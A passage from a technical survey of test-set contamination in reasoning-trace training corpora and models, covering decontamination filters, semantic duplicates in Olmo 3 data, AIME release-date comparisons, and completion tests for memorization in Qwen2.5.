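Muennighoff and colleagues also excluded some problems by source, without comparing text. They left out the 2022 and 2023 AIME exams, which they used during development, and the 2024 exam. This method is dependable when each problem is labeled with its origin, but it covers only the source it is applied to. NuminaMath, which supplied more than half of the pool, also contains AIME problems, and the 8-gram check did not cover the 2022 and 2023 exams, so the development problems could have entered through NuminaMath. This wouldn't directly affect the final AIME 2024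 score, but it might have affected decisions the team made during development.

Every such filter also checks only against a particular list of tests. The s1K pool contains 515 problems from JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, and the full JEEBench evaluation set is the same size. Muennighoff and colleagues had no reason to remove these problems because they didn't score their model on JEEBench. But Guha and colleagues do use JEEBench as a test, and one of the models they scored on it was a Qwen model they had trained on AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, a corpus whose sources include the s1K pool. That model may well have been trained on JEEBench problems.

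### AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled the corpus described in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* from about twenty others, including NuminaMath, OpenR1-Math, OpenThoughts, Bespoke-Stratos and s1K. They kept existing traces that passed verification and used DeepSeek-R1 to generate new ones for problems that had none.

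The abstract reports "meticulous cleaning to eliminate test set contamination", but the main text describes only semantic deduplication. The team computed an embedding for each entry, compared the entries with one another, and kept one representative of each group of similar entries. The text gives no threshold and names no evaluation set for this step.

Semantic deduplication can catch rewordings that a string filter would miss. But it compares the corpus only with itself, and removing a test problem entirely requires comparing the corpus with the test set. If a MATH-500 problem appears in twelve versions, deduplication leaves one. This still helps, because the problem then appears less often in training.

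The benchmark scores are therefore hard to interpret. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the corpus scored 96.2% on MATH-500, against 94.3% for DeepSeek's model of the same size, which was trained on R1's traces. The difference is nine or ten problems, and a modest overlap between the corpus and the benchmark could explain it. On AIME 2024 the two models scored almost the same, 72.7% and 72.6%. Zhao and colleagues may have removed every MATH-500 problem, but readers would need to know the filtering method and which benchmarks it covered to judge.

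### OpenR1-Math-220k

Hugging Face's release post for OpenR1-Math-220k describes several checks, all on answers. Math-Verify compared R1's answers with the reference answers, and a Llama model re-evaluated some of the rejected ones. These checks don't detect contamination, because a test problem with a correct solution passes them. Such a problem may even be more likely to pass than others if R1 was trained on it.

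The project's code repository contains a decontamination script that Hugging Face modelled on the s1K procedure. It compares a dataset's problems with several benchmark datasets, using 8-grams by default, and deletes matches only if the user adds an option. The instructions demonstrate the script on a set of programming problems and don't mention running it on OpenR1-Math-220k.

The corpus nevertheless had few matches to MATH-500 in both audits of finished datasets. Hugging Face may have filtered the corpus without saying so in the post, or the selected parts of NuminaMath 1.5 may have contained few MATH-500 problems.

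| Corpus | Check for test problems | Threshold | Evaluation sets covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | Character similarity and shared n-grams | 75% similarity or one run of 13 tokens | The project's own benchmarks, which include AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 |
| s1K | Shared n-grams | 8-gram | MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2024 |
| AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | Cleaning by an unstated method, plus semantic deduplication within the corpus | Not stated | Not stated |
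| OpenR1-Math-220k | None in the release post; a script in the repository | 8-gram by default | Not stated for this corpus |

For OpenThoughts3, it isn't clear whether the benchmarks in the table include the four that Guha and colleagues held back until the end, such as AIME 2025.

### Test problems inside the traces

The string filters in the table apply to problem statements. Guha and colleagues tested theirs only on questions, and the Hugging Face script reads the problem column by default. None of the four teams describes searching the traces for test problems.

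A trace can contain a test problem even when its question is unrelated to any test. For example, while solving a question about paths on a grid, a teacher model might write that the question resembles a certain AIME problem, restate that problem and give its answer. The filter would pass the question, and the AIME problem would enter the corpus with its answer. For a model like s1-32B, which learned to predict traces but not questions, this could be worse than having the same problem in the question field, because the model would learn to reproduce the quoted problem.

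How often this happens is unknown, and the existing filters would have to be changed to measure it. The similarity test doesn't work for this. If a 12,000-character trace quotes a 300-character problem in full, the score is only 2.5%, because the common subsequence can't be longer than the problem.

The n-gram test would work better, but it would produce more false matches. Traces in the s1K pool average about 3,600 tokens. A trace of that length contains 3,588 runs of 13 tokens, compared with 88 in a 100-token question, so it has about forty times as many chances to match a test problem by accident, for instance through a standard formula. Requiring a longer run would remove most of these accidental matches. A language model could then judge the remaining candidates, much as NVIDIA's *LLM-based data decontamination* uses one to judge pairs of questions.

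The s1K traces passed through one check of this kind, though it wasn't designed for decontamination. Google's Gemini API can stop a response with a "recitation error" when the text is too close to existing material. Muennighoff and colleagues got this error when evaluating Gemini on their benchmarks, so they had to enter all 30 AIME 2024 problems by hand on the website, where it did not occur. When they collected the traces, they dropped all 4,913 questions that produced an error of any type. Some of these may have been recitation errors, but the paper doesn't break them down by type, and a response that only restated a well-known question might also have triggered one.

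## Paraphrased test problems in the Olmo 3 training data

Filters like those used for OpenThoughts3 and s1K miss an unknown number of reworded test problems. To count them, a researcher needs a model's full training data and must know how its developers filtered that data. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of language models, in late 2025. It published the data for every stage of training, from web text to reinforcement learning, along with its decontamination tool, decon.

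The data also includes several of the corpora discussed so far. About 753,000 of the mathematics examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, come from OpenThoughts3. An earlier training stage includes traces from OpenThoughts2 and rewritten solutions from OpenMathReasoning. The reinforcement learning stage uses problems from Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO.

### How decon grows and scores a match

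Decon splits each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage, and indexes their n-grams. It then samples n-grams at regular intervals from each training document and looks them up in the index. Nearly all lookups find no match, which keeps the search fast.

When an n-gram matches, decon lists every test item that contains it. It then scans the document in both directions from that point, counting further matches for each item on the list. It drops an item after 11 misses and stops when the list is empty or the document ends. Because decon allows some misses, a match can continue past a changed word or an inserted phrase.

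The score for the question is a weighted share:

> overlap = (total weight of the question's n-grams found in the training text) ÷ (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

Rare n-grams count more than common ones, so a stock phrase like the one in AIME problems adds little to the score. If the item has an answer, decon also looks for it near the matched question. The question normally makes up 75% of the final score and the answer 25%, but a short question counts for less. Short items also need a closer match than long ones.

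The earlier test problem about multiples of 6 has 15 words and 13 three-word runs. Changing 200 to 300 alters three of these runs and leaves ten, so with equal weights the overlap would be 10/13, or 77%. The problem has only three 13-word runs, and the change alters all of them. The version about lockers shares no run of either length with the original, so decon would have no initial match to expand.

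The Olmo team focused its decontamination on data used late in training, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most near the end. They ran decon on the midtraining data, 100 billion tokens used after the main pretraining. For fine-tuning and later stages, they used a simpler rule and looked for training examples that shared at least half of a test item's 8-grams. A duplicate in the pretraining text may therefore be one that decon never checked.

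### Semantic duplicates of coding problems

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports a search for remaining contamination, which it calls "soft" when it consists of semantic duplicates. The researchers computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data and for all the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that doesn't write long reasoning traces. For each test item, they took the 100 closest texts and had a language model compare each one with the item, much as in the DeepMath-103K audit.

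Every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. The single closest text was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP items and 28% of CodeForces items. The CodeForces rate depends heavily on how far the search goes, and searching all the pretraining data would probably raise it.

They also checked two sets of logic puzzles. They found no duplicates of MuSR, which consists of long stories such as murder mysteries. But the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half the items in ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles. A string filter should have caught these, since ZebraLogic was one of the Olmo team's own benchmarks.

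The 76% is based on a broad definition of a duplicate. For CodeForces, the judge could accept a pair of problems that shared a key insight, and a second check asked whether the training problem gave significant help with a major part of the test problem. The team later sorted 2,350 of the accepted pairs by type:

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
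| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| More general problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs are the same problem, worded identically or differently. These are shares of pairs, so they don't give the share of test items with a true paraphrase. For CodeForces, that share could be well below 76%.

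The task in one MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it to a training problem about finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. If each 0 becomes 1 and each 1 becomes −1, the same algorithm solves both. A model that has learned the algorithm still has to infer that this replacement works.

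Another MBPP item is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the training data contains one in a different programming language. It's unlikely that anyone copied it from MBPP. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an intermediate version of the same study, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) note that semantic duplicates can arise when people independently invent similar examples.

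### What the Olmo 3 data shows about mathematics

The study gives no rate for mathematics, and we can't infer one from the coding rates. Many programmers need to compute the volume of a sphere, but few people would independently come up with the combination of conditions in an AIME problem. Within coding, harder problems also had fewer duplicates. Among about 350 million texts, the team found tens of duplicates for a typical MBPP item, sometimes as many as a hundred, but only a few for a typical CodeForces problem. Contest mathematics is probably more like CodeForces, although people also copy and translate contest problems on purpose.

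The Olmo team's checks cover mathematics, but they only detect matching text. Decon found all of GSM8K in the midtraining sources. To measure the effect of such leaks, the team trained one model on the original data and another on the decontaminated data. The second model did better on GSM8K. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same result and attributed it to the leaked problems being in a different format from the test.

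Decontamination substantially lowered the score on MATH. The team removed matches to the benchmarks' training problems as well as their test problems, so the drop could reflect the loss of test answers or the loss of practice problems.

The Olmo team also deliberately produced practice material of this kind, generating 100 similar problems with solutions for each of 7,500 MATH training problems. In a trial run, training on a mixture of this material and ordinary web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. None of the generated problems derives from test problems, but MATH's training and test problems are of the same types, so some of the generated ones may well be close to test problems.

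### Training on duplicates and on near neighbors

To measure how much duplicates help, the soft-contamination team fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. For comparison, they also trained the model on embedding neighbors, texts from the Olmo data that were close to test items by embedding but were not duplicates. Where the table gives two scores, the first is for the half with duplicates in the training data and the second is for the held-out half:

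| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5% / 87.9% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Embedding neighbors | 65.3% to 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

The MuSR duplicates change the details of a murder mystery but keep the reasoning and the culprit. The ZebraLogic duplicates in the table are paraphrases. A version that also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories lowered accuracy to about 28%.

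The largest gain was 22 percentage points on MuSR. The model improved just as much on the held-out half, for which it had seen no duplicates, so the gain has little to do with remembering particular mysteries. The model must have learned something that applies to MuSR mysteries in general, perhaps by imitating how Claude works through them. Training on exact duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score by 16.6 points on the trained half but by only 2.4 on the held-out half, as one would expect if the model had mostly memorized solutions.

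MuSR is also the least contaminated of the three tests. Olmo 3's training data already contained about half of ZebraLogic and semantic duplicates of all of MBPP, so the "held-out" halves of those benchmarks were not really new to the model.

In a second experiment, the team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries, and trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models for ten passes. Compared with clean data, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points on the duplicated mysteries and by 10 to 11 points on held-out ones.

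Exact copies again had a more specific effect. After training on them, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on the copied mysteries and 75.0% on the others. After training on semantic duplicates, it scored 77.6% on the mysteries that had been duplicated and 74.7% on the others. Both kinds of training taught the model about equally well how to solve such mysteries.

The team describes this dose as realistic, but it comes from their estimate for MBPP, where duplicates are unusually common. It would be far too high for CodeForces, and the Olmo data contains no natural duplicates of MuSR. The number of passes also matters. After five passes, semantic duplicates had made no difference to Olmo 3's accuracy on held-out mysteries, and the Olmo team's recipe for fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think uses only two passes. The experiment shows that semantic duplicates can raise scores on held-out items, but it does not measure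 how much they raised any released model's scores.

### What other developers disclose

Filters based on wording are standard. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* surveys nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every method the developers describe compares strings. The filter for DeepSeek-R1, the teacher for many trace corpora, used 10-grams. The filters for Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo 3 used 13-grams, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 used 20-grams together with exact and partial string matching. The Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check but doesn't explain it. Reports on newer models often don't discuss decontamination or only refer readers to older reports.

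Some pipelines outside the survey are exceptions, such as the Nemotron pipeline, which uses a judge. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a computer security model, describes an 8-gram check followed by an embedding search that starts from each benchmark item.

Some developers also publish how many examples they removed, but a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a dataset was heavily contaminated. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists removals for each fine-tuning dataset. The highest rate is 17.41%, or 60,367 examples from one multilingual dataset, but according to a note, most of these were false positives.

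### Contamination or practice

Researchers disagree about whether gains from semantic duplicates are contamination or legitimate learning. The soft-contamination team treats them as contamination because people read benchmark scores as evidence of general reasoning. The model gained about 20 points on MuSR but did no better on True Detective, another set of mysteries. The team calls this "shallow generalization", meaning the improvement extends only to similar items.

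The evidence that the improvement stops there is not strong. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so the test may be too hard to show progress. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model's score on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program.

The opposing view is that developers want models to handle common tasks, and that training on those tasks is a reasonable way to achieve this. Students prepare for the AIME with past papers, and their results are still considered valid. The soft-contamination team accepts this objection as valid, but replies that developers should then openly say they no longer keep training and test material strictly separate. The team adds that a model that only interpolates between familiar examples may still fail where one that generalizes further would succeed.

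No agreed threshold separates the two. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares training sets for language models, calls the definition of contamination potentially subjective. It warns that even for plain token overlap, a threshold of 20% could produce many false positives, while 80% could miss real cases.

The disagreement is largely about what a score should measure. Practice on the same kind of problem undermines a score meant to show how a model handles unfamiliar kinds of problems, even if the test never leaked. But practice is fair if the score is meant to show how well a model solves a known kind of problem, as long as the test items themselves are new.

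Under either definition, whether a problem counts as contaminated doesn't settle whether a model memorized a particular solution. The broad definition can count a problem as contaminated because the model was trained on other problems that use the same algorithm, but the model may reuse that method and still compute the answer. Under the narrow definition, a problem can count as clean because no copy of it turned up, even if the model learned a full plan for solving it in training rather than devising one on the spot.

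A more useful question is whether the training text could have given the model the answer or only the method. Where it could have given the answer, as with the lockers problem, a researcher would still need to show that the model does better on that problem than on new problems of the same type.

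## AIME 2024 and AIME 2025: release dates as a check

New AIME problems appear every February, when students sit the exam. A corpus and a model finished before a problem was released cannot contain a copy of it. Checking release dates requires no access to the training data, and it works even when problems have been reworded, which can defeat a text filter. If a model does much better on an old exam than on a new one of equal difficulty, it was probably trained on the old one.

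The check should use the model's release date rather than the "knowledge cutoff" its developer states. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains that the cutoff usually describes the pretraining data and that developers can add newer material in later training. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cutoff of January 2025 but was released in February 2026, so it could have been exposed to any contest in between.

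### MathArena's comparison with human results

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe a public leaderboard built on this idea. They run models on a new contest within hours or days of its end, sample four answers per problem and average the scores. The leaderboard marks any model that came out after the contest. By late 2025 they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

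Balunovic and colleagues also compared scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using students' results to adjust for difficulty. As a hypothetical example, if the top tenth of students solved at least 10 of 15 problems in 2024 and at least 9 in 2025, a model that scores 60% on the 2025 exam should score about 67% on the 2024 one. Most models beat their expected 2024 score by 10% to 20%, which the researchers attribute to contamination. The excess was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), perhaps because fewer training sets include this less prominent contest.

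QwQ-32B-Preview beat its expected score by nearly 60%, but it isn't clear whether this and the other margins are percentage points or relative differences. The model scored 33.3% on AIME 2025. If the two exams were about equally hard, a margin of nearly 60 points would put its AIME 2024 score above 90%, while a relative margin of nearly 60% would put it just above 50%. The relative reading seems more believable for an early reasoning model. If the other margins are relative too, a model with an expected score of 50% beat it by only 5 to 10 points.

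Human results are an imperfect guide to difficulty because models and students find different problems hard. Across the contests, the models averaged 68.6% on number theory but 48.8% on combinatorics. An exam with more combinatorics could therefore lower the models' scores without changing the students'. The HMMT results weaken this objection, since a general mismatch between models and people should have appeared there too.

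However, contamination explains only part of the scores. DeepSeek released its distilled models, the small ones trained on R1's traces, before AIME 2025 took place. The 32-billion-parameter model still scored 60.0% on the exam, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.0%.

### The OpenThinker scores

Guha and colleagues report scores on both exams for three generations of OpenThinker, the 7-billion-parameter models they trained on successive OpenThoughts corpora:

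| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 29.3% | 25.3% | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 60.7% | 38.7% | 22.0 | 12.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 69.0% | 53.3% | 15.7 | 12.4 |

The last column shows how much the gap could vary through the choice of problems alone. With 30 problems in each year and scores of p₁ and p₂, the formula is:

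> standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30 )

For OpenThinker3, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0071 + 0.0083), or about 12 points. Two standard errors either side of the 15.7-point gap span about −9 to 40 points, so the gap is compatible with no difference. Even OpenThinker2's 22-point gap is less than two standard errors from zero.

The formula assumes that the model either always or never solves a given problem. If it solves some problems half the time, the true figure is somewhat lower. But running the model more often doesn't remove the uncertainty. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that repeated attempts reduce the noise on each problem without adding new problems, so it treats problems as the unit in its significance tests.

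MathArena's published intervals don't follow this rule. OpenThinker-32B, a larger model in the series, scored 56.7% on AIME 2025, with a 95% interval of ±8.9 points. That width assumes 120 independent answers, four for each of the 30 problems. Counting only the 30 problems would double it to ±17.7 points. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how consistently the model solves each problem.

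### Harder problems or remembered ones

AIME 2025 may simply have been harder, which would also explain these gaps. Guha and colleagues list nine models of similar size, including OpenThinker3, and eight of them scored 7 to 21 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, for example, fell from 51.3% to 38.0%. The exception was the Qwen model trained on AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, which scored 28.3% on AIME 2024 and 28.7% on AIME 2025. That corpus has the least clearly documented filter of the four compared earlier, so the size of the gap doesn't track what is known about filtering.

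A harder exam would likely produce similar gaps across this many models. But most of these models descend from Qwen2.5, so they could share an exposure to AIME 2024 that came before any trace corpus. The nine gaps also aren't independent evidence, because they all depend on the same 60 problems.

Tuning may also contribute. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose their recipe, using AIME 2024 as one of the benchmarks and holding back AIME 2025. Repeatedly choosing the recipe that scores best on an exam can raise the score on that exam even if none of its problems are in the training data. Balunovic and colleagues count this as a form of contamination too.

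The OpenThinker3 corpus came out in June 2025, four months after AIME 2025, so the exam isn't strictly a clean test for this model. The case against copying depends instead on the team's string filter.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looks more closely at one such gap. Its model, with a training cutoff of July 2024, scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on AIME 2025. The study separates attempts in which the model finished its reasoning from those in which it did not:

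| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems on which the model finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when it finished | 90.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy when it did not finish | 6.6% | 0% |

The study attributes most of the drop to harder or less familiar problems, which the model more often failed to finish. It interprets the 6.6% as a probable sign of remembered answers. If so, remembered answers add only about 2.5 points to the score on the older problems, since the model failed to finish 38% of them.

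The evidence for both conclusions is limited. The model left 19 of the 2025 problems unfinished, and if its true accuracy on them were also 6.6%, it would still get none right about a quarter of the time. Exposure could also help a model finish, because a model that has memorized the plan of a solution may spend less time on false starts. Part of the difference in finishing rates would then come from memorization.

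Hugging Face reported that OpenR1-Qwen-7B, which it had trained on OpenR1-Math-220k, scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 and 40% on AIME 2025. The lack of a drop is only weak evidence that the model had not memorized the older exam, because the AIME 2025 score covers just 15 problems. The release post appeared between the two halves of that exam, which took place on February 6 and 12, according to *USA* (2026). The 40% therefore corresponds to six correct answers. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 15 points, so the result is compatible with a sizeable gap in either direction.

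### Old twins of new problems

A new exam can also contain questions that were already online. Soon after the first half of AIME 2025, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos was surprised by how well small distilled models had done on it. He used OpenAI's Deep Research to search the web for similar problems and found the first question on the question-and-answer site Quora.

The AIME problem is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, they are b + 7 and 9b + 7. The Quora question is in which bases 9b + 7 is divisible by b + 7, so the digits are already converted to algebra. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70. A model that had learned a solution to the Quora question would only need to recognize the problem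 and add two numbers.

Balunovic and colleagues then searched for the rest and found similar questions online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Six of the eight were on Math StackExchange, one of the sources for the DeepMath-103K pool, so similar questions could easily enter a trace corpus. Exam dates don't help identify them, and neither does a string filter if the wording differs.

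The usual reply is that a twin of an easy question is little evidence about the hard ones. Balunovic and colleagues found that the eight problems with listed twins were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. The problems' positions support this, since AIME problems get harder through each exam. The eight are numbers 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 of the first exam and 2, 7 and 10 of the second, so none is among the last five of either.

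The strength of this reply depends on the model. OpenThinker3's 53.3% is equivalent to solving 16 problems, so at least eight of those must have had no known twin. The distilled 1.5B model's 20% is equivalent to solving only six, all of which could have had twins. Papailiopoulos's doubt was about small models like this one. Twins probably don't account for all of these models' correct answers, because many of the matches are only similar in form, but the score alone can't rule out that they do.

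Mathematicians discussed the same objection in Rute's (2025) thread, *AIME 2025 and data contamination*. Joseph Myers, who had helped select problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad, replied that some similarity to known problems is inevitable, especially at the level of the AIME, and that spotting similarities is a large part of solving problems. A student who already knows a problem also gets full marks for it. But for a researcher who needs to know whether a model worked out a particular answer, a very similar problem in the training data is almost as damaging as an exact copy.

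### Dated forum posts and web crawls

Thirty problems a year are too few to support firm conclusions, but dated forum posts can supply more. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* introduces LiveAoPSBench, an evaluation set built from recent, dated posts on the AoPS forum. Models did significantly worse on later posts, and the paper suggests that their success on older ones may come from having seen them in pretraining.

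A single difficult exam is less likely to explain a decline across many dates. But forum users choose what to post, and if they began posting harder problems, scores would fall without any memorization. A post's date may also be much later than the problem's. If users reposted old problems, a model that had memorized them would score higher on the later part of the set, which would hide some of the effect of exposure.

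Web crawls provide more direct evidence that models could have been exposed to AIME 2024. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches large text collections for exact runs of words from benchmark problems. It covers two older training collections, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and six snapshots from Common Crawl, an organization that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The numbers after "CC" give the year and week of the snapshot:

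| Text collection | Flagged share of AIME 2024 | Problems out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pile (training part) | 0.0% | 0 |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.0% | 0 |
| CC-2025-05 | 10.0% | 3 |
| CC-2025-08 | 3.3% | 1 |
| CC-2025-13 | 6.7% | 2 |
| CC-2025-18 | 40.0% | 12 |
| CC-2025-21 | 40.0% | 12 |
| CC-2025-26 | 13.3% | 4 |

The two zeros are expected because both older collections contain only text gathered before the exam. The later counts go up and down because each crawl visits a different selection of pages. The counts aren't cumulative, so a developer who used all six crawls would have collected at least 12 of the problems and possibly many more.

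These crawls can't have affected Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, but the AIME 2024 problems had been public for seven months by then.

### Dates combined with a text check

Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, used both release dates and a string filter to check for contamination. For each test problem, a search program found the three most relevant traces or pieces of traces and added them to the model's prompt. They did not train on the traces. One collection had 59,000 problems from the s1 pipeline with traces by a Gemini model, and the other had 114,000 from the OpenThoughts recipe with traces by QwQ-32B.

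As test problems, they chose AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, both published after the two problem collections. They then compared runs of 13 tokens in each sample with those in each test question, using the Jaccard similarity:

> similarity = (number of different runs found in both texts) ÷ (number of different runs found in either text)

They removed samples with a similarity above 0.05, about 1.8% of the data. This rule is less sensitive to stock phrases than the OpenThoughts3 filter, which discards a question for a single shared run, but it depends heavily on the length of the text being compared. If a 3,600-token trace quoted an entire 100-token question, the similarity would be 88/3,588, or 0.025, and the filter would keep the trace. If a 512-token piece of that trace contained the whole question, its similarity would be 0.18, and the filter would remove it. The protection therefore depends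 on whether the team compared problems, whole traces or pieces.

The filter matters less for AIME 2025 than it would for AIME 2024, because the problem collections predate the test and can't include its questions. They could still include older problems that are nearly identical. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that many retrieved traces had embeddings close to those of the test questions, which they regard as normal for a search meant to find related problems.

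Traces cut into pieces raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 53.3% to 80.0% and GPT-5's from 86.7% to 91.7%. Both models came out after AIME 2025 and may have been exposed to it, but that applies equally to the runs with and without traces. When the search returned only final written solutions, Gemini's score rose only to 68.3% and GPT-5's fell to 81.7%. If the gains came mainly from leaked answers, the final solutions should have helped about as much as the traces.

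### AIME 2026 as the clean set

Whether an exam is clean depends on the model. By release date alone, exposure to copies of the problems looks like this:

| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| OpenThinker3-7B | June 2025 | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | August 2025 | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
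| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Some researchers now choose tests by release date. *Seirênes* (2026), which trains Qwen models partly on OpenR1-Math, includes AIME 2026 because the exam is newer than all the models the paper starts from. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026* documents the exam as a standard task in a public suite of evaluations. But in May 2026, *SOD* (2026) still described the 2024 and 2025 exams as recent enough to reduce the risk of contamination, which is true only for models with training cutoffs before those exams.

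AIME 2026 is already no longer useful for testing the strongest models. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that MathArena has retired it and HMMT 2026 because of saturation and concerns about contamination. GPT-5.5, which came out after both exams, scored 97% on each. Its scores could partly reflect memorization, but the saturation is real. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, before AIME 2026 was held, and in the *Seirênes* tests it scored 93.3% on that exam and 90.0% on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

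MathArena now takes its questions from new research papers. It publishes two of its three question sets monthly and retires each edition of its final-answer set after three months. Dekoninck and colleagues find that a model almost always performs very consistently on editions from before and after the model's release. They consider the old contests useful mainly for smaller models and for testing new training methods.

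Smaller open models are also the ones whose activations outside researchers can record. For Qwen2.5, AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 contain 60 problems that it can't have copied, though some closely resemble older problems. Release dates don't show whether it was exposed to AIME 2024. A more direct test is to give the model the beginning of a problem and see whether it can complete the text.

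## Tests for remembered problems in Qwen2.5 and in models trained on traces

Many models trained on trace corpora start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, including the OpenThinker models, s1-32B, and four of the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. They inherit whatever exposure Qwen2.5 had to benchmark problems, however carefully the corpus builders filtered their own data.

Outsiders can't search Alibaba's training data, so they have to look for signs of memorization in what Qwen2.5 writes or in the probabilities it assigns to words.

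### Completing a problem from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give a model only the first part of a problem and let it continue the text, taking the most likely token at each step. In the main version of the test, they omit the chat template, the markers that normally identify text as a user's message to be answered. They then check whether the model reproduces the rest of the problem exactly and whether its continuation contains the correct answer.

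When given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the original ending, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question about divisors, with five options, and chose 16. Mathematical skill doesn't help a model reproduce the original ending, because the opening words contain no clue that the problem is about 2²⁴.

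The table gives the share of problems that each model restored exactly from the first 80%, 60% and 40% of the text:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2% | 40.2 / 21.2 / 8.2% | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 55.4 / 42.2 / 36.1% | 49.4 / 33.7 / 28.9% | 4.8 / 0 / 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 / 20.0 / 16.7% | 30.0 / 13.3 / 10.0% | 13.3 / 0 / 0% |
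| AIME 2025 | 16.7 / 0 / 0% | 10.0 / 0 / 0% | 10.0 / 0 / 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 / 0 / 0% | 4.0 / 0 / 0% | 5.0 / 0 / 0% |

The developers of the LiveMathBench benchmark update it with new problems. Wu and colleagues used the 100 problems of the May 2025 version, which came out after all three models.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version specialized in mathematics, restored 273 of the 500 MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, and Llama restored 19. The figures for 80% are less informative because the last fifth of an AIME problem is often a stock phrase that a model can guess, such as the one about relatively prime integers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored five AIME 2025 problems from that much text, although the exam took place months after the model's release. Guessing did not work at 60%, where the model restored none of the AIME 2025 problems but six from AIME 2024. If the two exams were equally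 easy to complete, a split of six to none in either direction would occur only about one time in forty.

The answers follow the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given the full text, and 41.2% when given only the first 40% of each problem. On AIME 2024 it got four problems right with the full text and four with 40% of it. On AIME 2025 it got five right with the full text, one with 80% and none with less. Its correct answers on AIME 2024 could therefore all come from memory, while those on AIME 2025 depended on having the whole problem.

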